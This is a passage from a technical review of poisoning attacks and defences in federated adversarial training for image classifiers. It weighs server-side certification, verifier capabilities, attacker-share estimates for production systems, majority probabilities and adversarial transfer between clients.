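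Zizzo and colleagues conclude that a server can "out compute" the attacker by certifying more images than the attacker can handle. This is a reasonable description of their experiments, but one optimisation method's failure after three days is weak evidence about what other methods could do. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 network may have been too small to satisfy both aims, and that a larger one might satisfy them. If so, the defence could weaken as networks grow.

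The growing robustness is more encouraging than the stalling, because a faster computer might get the attacker past 500 images but wouldn't help much if the resulting model were robust anyway. This pattern makes sense because training a network to be provably robust on hundreds of varied images is close to certified training, a known way of making networks robust in general. But the evidence is a set of curves for one small MNIST network, and nobody has derived how many images would be enough.

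Real attackers would usually know less than this one. The server can keep its images secret, or draw new ones each round if it has enough data. But an attacker may guess what sort of images they are, because the clients' data should be similar.

### What certification proves

The proof applies to the certified images and the certified budget. If the server certifies an image of a 7 at a budget of 0.1, then no perturbation of up to 0.1 makes the model misclassify it, regardless of who trained the model or how. Zizzo and colleagues therefore call the certification algorithm itself "unassailable". However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network, and that networks can be built to exploit the difference.

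At the full MNIST budget of 0.25, even the honest model has no certified accuracy, so the server can't prove robustness on any image. The loss at that budget can still help detect an attack by showing that a model differs from the previous one, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust.

The server can only estimate what share of the images it hasn't checked could be certified. If it draws 1,000 images at random and certifies 91.4% of them, the share for similar images is probably within about two percentage points of that. If it draws 100 and certifies 60%, the margin is about ten points. These margins assume that the model didn't depend on which images the server drew. That assumption fails if an attacker knows the images, and good results on them are then little evidence about other images. Using fresh, secret images would restore the assumption and would require only more data.

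A proof for all inputs would avoid the problem. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows two inputs through the network together and bounds how far apart their outputs can be. The aim is to prove that any two sufficiently close inputs get the same label if the network is confident about both. Earlier tools for this kind of proof could handle 15 ReLU neurons, and this one handles up to 500. The MNIST network in the 2021 paper has a single layer with 1,000, so that paper's certification defence can't yet use this approach.

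### Skipped rounds and slow drift

Skipping a round keeps out a bad model but also discards the honest clients' updates. If malicious clients attack every time they have a majority, the server in the 2021 simulation has to skip about 23% of rounds, and training takes about 30% longer, which is tolerable. But Zizzo and colleagues also mention systems that clients can join at will, where attackers could fill one quorum after another. The server would then reject every update, and the global model would never improve. Certification also doesn't identify which clients caused a rejection, so the server can't simply exclude them.

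Certification doesn't stop slow drift either, which gradual adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU) could cause, because the rule still compares each model only with the previous one. The honest MNIST model's certified accuracy at 0.1 could lose a tenth of its value each round, falling from 91.4% to about 32% after ten rounds. The certified loss at 0.25 could likewise rise by 10% a round and reach the backdoored model's level in about twenty rounds.

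Zizzo and colleagues exclude this by assuming that attackers join rounds at random and can't coordinate across several rounds. With median aggregation and five clients per round, the assumption is fairly safe, because attackers would rarely have a majority ten times in a row and honest clients would repair some of the damage in other rounds. It's less safe with plain averaging, where a minority of attackers can influence every round.

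Comparing each model with the best earlier one would limit the total loss to 10%, but the server would sometimes reject honest models after an unusually good round. The server would also need to certify every model on the same images, or on enough images to make the results comparable, which conflicts slightly with using fresh images.

### Labelled data and secure aggregation

The defence needs labelled images on the server. These experiments used 6,000 for MNIST and 5,100 for CIFAR-10. A company training an image classifier might be able to buy or label a few thousand pictures, but collecting hospital records might raise the privacy problems that federated learning is supposed to avoid. The images also have to resemble the clients' data, or the server could accept a model that is robust on the server's images but weak on the clients'.

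*BaFFLe* (2020), a defence against backdoors, avoids this problem by asking a changing group of clients to test the global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. Clients could in principle vote on robustness in the same way, but certifying even a hundred images takes a lot of computation for a phone. Malicious clients can also vote, so a federation that can't guarantee an honest majority among the clients who train the model may not have one among those who test it.

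*BaFFLe* bases the decision only on the global model, so the server never has to see individual updates. The same is true of certification, so both work with secure aggregation, unlike the usual robust aggregation rules. This matters because a server that uses secure aggregation has few other ways to check for attacks.

However, the 2021 defence as a whole doesn't have this advantage, because the server takes a median before it certifies the result. If it used a plain average instead, a single malicious client could spoil the round with an extreme update. With 35% of clients malicious and five clients in each quorum, 88% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. Certification would keep the spoiled models out, but the server might have to skip nearly nine rounds in ten. Robust aggregation is therefore useful even if certification can catch every bad model that gets past it, because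 it lets training continue in rounds where attackers are a minority.

### What verifiers can handle now

Zizzo and colleagues used small networks, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST, and four convolutional and three fully connected layers for CIFAR-10. They report that DeepZ can take a few seconds per image on complex data. Larger networks take much longer. In 2018, Singh and colleagues needed an average of 133 seconds per image for a network with 88,500 hidden units. At that speed, certifying 100 images one after another would take nearly four hours, and a server would have to do it every round.

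Verification tools have improved a lot since then, as an annual competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen tools and 30 sets.

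The best tools combine fast limits like DeepZ's with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases whenever the limits are too loose. In the toy example, a tool could handle inputs with positive and negative $x_4$ separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the calculation is exact and would prove the label with a constant of only 0.1, where the zonotope alone failed. However, every further neuron of uncertain sign can double the number of cases. Some tools still use zonotopes, including PyRAT, which came third.

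The table shows results for the larger image classifiers. "Solved" means that a tool either proved the label or found an adversarial example before time ran out.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the best tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 89 |
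| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 (next best 61.5) |

The figure of 138 million parameters comes from only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to a single pixel. The two rows on residual networks, where the tools had 100 seconds per problem, are a better guide to what a server could expect. The people who set these problems had removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the tools should verify a larger share of ordinary images.

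Transformers are much harder to verify for their size. The networks in the table are tiny, and their perturbation budget was only 1/255. The overall winner scored 61.5%. Another tool, ACT, recorded a perfect score, but I would be cautious about that result.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the problem set can't expose a tool that wrongly claims a proof, because hardly any of its images have a known adversarial example. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They penalised eight of the thirteen tools at least once, including the winner, so a server should not assume that a tool's output is always correct.

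Progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training as well as from better tools. The 2026 competition included networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. At the usual budget of 8/255, the best of these had 35.49% certified accuracy and 57.19% clean accuracy. The honest model of 2021 had 72.71% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at that budget, though some of the difference in certified accuracy is due to the stronger verifier. Even for the networks trained to be certified, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 1.3% of images at 8/255 and on up to 14.3% at 2/255.

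If clients used certified training, the server could use certified accuracy at the full perturbation budget instead of relying on the loss. Zizzo and colleagues considered certified training in 2021 but decided against it because it lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does and can make a model less robust under PGD. They also regarded using it in federated learning as an open challenge.

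## Evidence from surveys and deployed systems

Simulations of attacks on federated adversarial training (FAT) assign the attacker a share of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimated how large that share could be in a production system. Their estimate was no more than 0.01% for model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into devices and sends manipulated updates. It was 0.1% for data poisoning, in which the attacker can only tamper with the data on the devices.

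### How many clients an attacker could control

In all the main simulated attacks on FAT, the attacker sends parameters of their choosing, so the lower estimate applies. The table converts each share into a number of devices for an app with a billion installations, roughly as many as Google's keyboard has.

| Attack or estimate | Malicious clients | Share (%) | Devices out of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
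| One-shot adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU) | 1 of 40 | 2.5 | 25 million |
| Gradual ARU | 5 or 10 of 40 | 12.5 or 25 | 125 or 250 million |
| "A Little Is Enough" against Bulyan | 12 of 51 | 23.5 | 235 million |
| Distilled or backdoored model against the median | 175 of 500 | 35 | 350 million |
| Distillation against Krum | 24 of 51 | 47 | 470 million |
| Production estimate, data poisoning | – | 0.1 | 1 million |
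| Production estimate, model poisoning | – | 0.01 | 100,000 |

Even one attacker among 40 clients is 250 times the share estimated for production systems. That estimate comes from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues support it with an argument about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, or rent or build a botnet. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins.

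This is convincing for a very large app, but the cost depends on the number of devices rather than their share of the clients. At $25 each, 25 million phones cost $625 million. In a federation with 10,000 users, adding 250 phones would give an attacker about 2.4% of the clients for roughly $6,000. The 0.01% estimate is therefore much less reassuring for small federations.

### Plain averaging and simple defences

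Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated poisoning at these low shares, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of whom the server picked 25 or 50 per round. They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. With 0.01% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, from 83.4% to 73.4% on the handwriting dataset FE-MNIST, and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. A loss of nine or ten points is a lot for a "highly robust" system, and the paper elsewhere calls a fall from 85% to 78–82% significant for a production service. (It also gives a second figure for FE-MNIST, a loss of only about two points.)

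Reporting accuracy from the best round of training inflates the results. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one attacker takes part in about 0.5% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 92%. The paper's attack on plain averaging scales the malicious update by a factor as large as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model as soon as the server picks one malicious client. The best round will often come before that happens.

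This matters for one-shot ARU, which needs only one client in one late round. At the production estimate, an attacker would have about a 22% chance of taking part at least once in the last 50 rounds. The server's operator could restore an earlier model if accuracy collapsed, but ARU would cause no visible collapse. Plain averaging therefore isn't safe for FAT just because attackers are rare.

Norm-bounding, a simple defence, probably stops this attack. It clips large updates before averaging them, which would remove most of the effect of one-shot ARU's greatly enlarged update. Gradual ARU uses smaller updates, but it needs several attackers in round after round, and with attackers at 0.01% of clients, most rounds would have none.

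In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm-bounding kept the loss of clean accuracy below one point when up to 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding. It did not fall with the trimmed mean or with Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. But Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when a server picks thousands of clients, while norm-bounding takes about as much as plain averaging. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also enough to stop data poisoning.

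All of these results concern clean accuracy. Norm-bounding limits only $L_2$ distance, which doesn't guarantee robustness. Kim and colleagues tested ARU only against the trimmed mean and the median, so the expected benefit of norm-bounding still needs to be tested.

### The chance of a malicious majority

In the 2021 simulation by Zizzo and colleagues, attackers controlled the median whenever they made up at least three of the five clients in a quorum. If a share $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks at random from a large population, the chance of this is

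$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five malicious clients. At $p = 0.35$, they come to 0.181, 0.049 and 0.005, or 23.5% in total.

| Malicious share of all clients | Chance per round | Expected number in 1,000 rounds | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 23.5% | 235 | practically 100% |
| 10% | 0.86% | 8.6 | 99.98% |
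| 1% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01% | one in 100 billion | 0.00000001 | one in 100 million |

When attackers make up 10% of clients, a malicious majority is fairly unlikely in any one round but almost certain to occur during a long training run. At 1% it is unlikely even over a long run, and at the production estimate it practically never happens. When the share of attackers $p$ is small, the chance of a malicious majority is roughly proportional to $p^3$, so reducing the share tenfold makes one about a thousand times less likely.

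Quorum size matters as much as the share of clients that attackers control. If attackers control 35% of clients, raising the quorum from five clients per round to 51 cuts their chance of holding a majority in a round from 23.5% to about 1.4%. If they control 10%, the chance with 51 clients is negligible even over 1,000 rounds. A server that can handle larger quorums has a simple protection against the 2021 attack.

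These figures are based on every client being equally likely to take part. With fake accounts, an attacker could control many clients without controlling as many devices. In a federation with 10,000 real clients, an attacker would need about 1,100 fake ones to reach 10% of all clients, and 5,400 to reach 35%. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service provider keeps fake accounts out, and argue that a provider who can't should fix that before using federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their estimate doesn't cover providers who don't follow it.

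Selection may also depend on which clients are available. Phones often take part only when they are idle, charging and on WiFi, as Zizzo and colleagues point out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that connection failures affect honest and malicious clients equally, but an attacker can keep its devices ready at all times. If 1% of clients are malicious and always available, while each honest client is available a tenth of the time, about 9% of the available clients are malicious. The chance of a malicious majority then rises from 0.001% to 0.67% per round, and the chance of at least one such majority in 1,000 rounds rises from 1% to 99.9%. This calculation doesn't apply if clients can join whenever they like, because an attacker could then fill a whole quorum.

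Cross-silo federations, such as those of banks or hospitals, have at most about 100 members, and all of them take part in every round. Attackers who compromise three of five hospitals therefore have a majority in every round, while attackers who compromise two never do. With plain averaging weighted by how much data each hospital has, one large hospital could also have more influence than the other four combined.

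Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such federations because the members have contracts, professionally maintained software and a lot to lose. They add that an attacker would need to stay inside an institution's systems for a long time, but one-shot ARU weakens this point because it needs only one round. The smallest possible attack compromises a single member, so the simulation with one attacker among 40 clients is fairly realistic here. Compromising 24 of 51 institutions would take a conspiracy, or perhaps a flaw in software they all use.

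### What benchmarks of poisoning measure

A large recent benchmark doesn't show whether attacks on robustness work across many defences. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. They measured accuracy and attack success rate, which is how often a targeted attack produces the wrong label the attacker chose. Neither metric measures how the model handles adversarial examples in general.

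None of the 15 attacks was built for federated adversarial training (FAT), although the list includes "A Little Is Enough" and model replacement, which other researchers have used against it. One backdoor attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to keep the malicious client's weights within a set distance of the global model, not to create adversarial images.

The "A Little Is Enough" attack lowered accuracy, averaged over all the defences, from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that the attack's standard formula gives too small a shift on CIFAR-10, so an attacker would have to adjust it by hand. The damage this attack did to federated adversarial training on MNIST in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to its effect on other datasets.

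FLTrust was the best defence against model poisoning, with an average accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.5% and 68.8% for the median. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. This could fail in FAT if the server trained only on unaltered images, because an ARU update also moves the model towards ordinary training and might match the server's direction better than an honest update. The server would presumably have to train adversarially too.

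Defences did worse with non-IID data. FLTrust was the only defence to average about 80% accuracy against model poisoning, and the next best averaged around 66%. The weaker results on non-IID data are a concern for federated adversarial training, which has trouble with such data even when all clients are honest.

The benchmark also has every client take part in every round, unlike a large production system. Some research still assumes large shares of malicious clients, even after *Back to the Drawing Board*. For example, *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) presents an attack on a ranking-based form of federated learning that aims to lower accuracy as far as possible, and it assumes by default that 20% of clients are malicious. By contrast, most FAT methods assume honest clients, as Qi and colleagues note.

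### Adversarial examples that transfer between clients

Xiong and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board* for the claim that poisoning mostly fails under realistic conditions, but they don't test it. They study how well one client's adversarial examples transfer to other clients' models, an attack that doesn't alter training.

Their theory concerns clients that each keep a locally trained model. It measures transfer by how close an example's loss is on the attacker's model, $\theta_A$, and the victim's model, $\theta_V$. If the loss can't change faster than a rate $\iota$ as the parameters change, then

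$$|L(\theta_V; x', y) - L(\theta_A; x', y)| \le \iota\,\|\theta_V - \theta_A\|$$

Both clients start each round from the same global model, so the distance between their models is zero at first. If $d_s$ is the distance after $s$ steps of local training, the proof shows in essence that

$$d_{s+1} \le b\,d_s + \eta\,G\,\|p_V - p_A\|$$

Here $p_V$ and $p_A$ are the shares of each class in the two clients' data, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the largest gradient, and $b$ is a constant. The more similar the class shares, the closer the models stay and the more likely an example that fools one is to fool the other.

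The proof implies that two clients with equal class shares end up with identical models, which would be true only if their images of each class were also equivalent. The inequality is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that transfer fails when the data differ. In the experiments, class differences and loss gaps had a moderate correlation, above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Models without adversarial training scored below 1% on transferred examples with both IID and non-IID data, so differences in data gave almost no practical protection.

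Federated adversarial training (FAT) helped a great deal. The table gives results for one of the two networks, a VGG11, under four attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last column adds a defence by Xiong and colleagues, which splits each image into components and learns which ones to weaken. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Data | Clean accuracy, FAT (%) | Accuracy on transferred examples, FAT (%) | With the added defence (%) |
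|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 93.5 | 78.0–84.2 | 79.9–85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 86.1 | 45.1–49.0 | 49.9–53.6 |
| SVHN | IID | 95.7 | 42.9–54.1 | 45.6–61.6 |
| SVHN | Non-IID | 93.6 | 27.4–32.9 | 28.5–36.3 |

These figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy under PGD on the victim's own model, which is usually a harder test, but they do suggest when an attacker would benefit from poisoning training. On non-IID SVHN, transferred examples already fool the honestly trained model on at least two thirds of images, so an attacker would gain little by destroying its robustness. An attacker would gain much more from an attack like ARU on IID CIFAR-10, where most transferred examples fail.

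The experiments used 10 or 100 clients, with 80% to 100% taking part in each round, so they resemble a large production system no more closely than the studies that Xiong and colleagues criticise. This limitation matters less for an attack by one client than for one that depends on the share of clients that are malicious.

### Production use and missing reports

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice in 2021. If such a system adopted federated adversarial training but kept plain averaging, a single client could replace its global model.

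There are reasons to doubt that many production systems use FAT. It demands a lot of computation from phones, and it needed careful tuning before it converged on FE-MNIST. Zizzo and colleagues note that such tuning isn't possible in every federation, because nobody can freely inspect the data. The experiments on FAT by Zizzo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues all used simulated clients and public datasets, so they can't show whether anyone uses FAT in production or has attacked it there.

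A lack of public reports would not show that deployed systems have escaped attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider may not notice even a loss of several points of clean accuracy, because it doesn't know what accuracy was possible. An attack on robustness is harder to notice, since clean accuracy may stay the same or rise. A later failure on an adversarial example doesn't show that anyone tampered with training, because honestly trained models also fail on many such examples. A provider that did discover an attack might not disclose it.

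The absence of public reports is weak evidence that a system has not been attacked if most attacks would go unreported. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that someone has attacked a given system. If 90% of attacks would lead to a public report, finding no report lowers that chance to about 1%. If only 5% would, it lowers the chance only to 9.5%.
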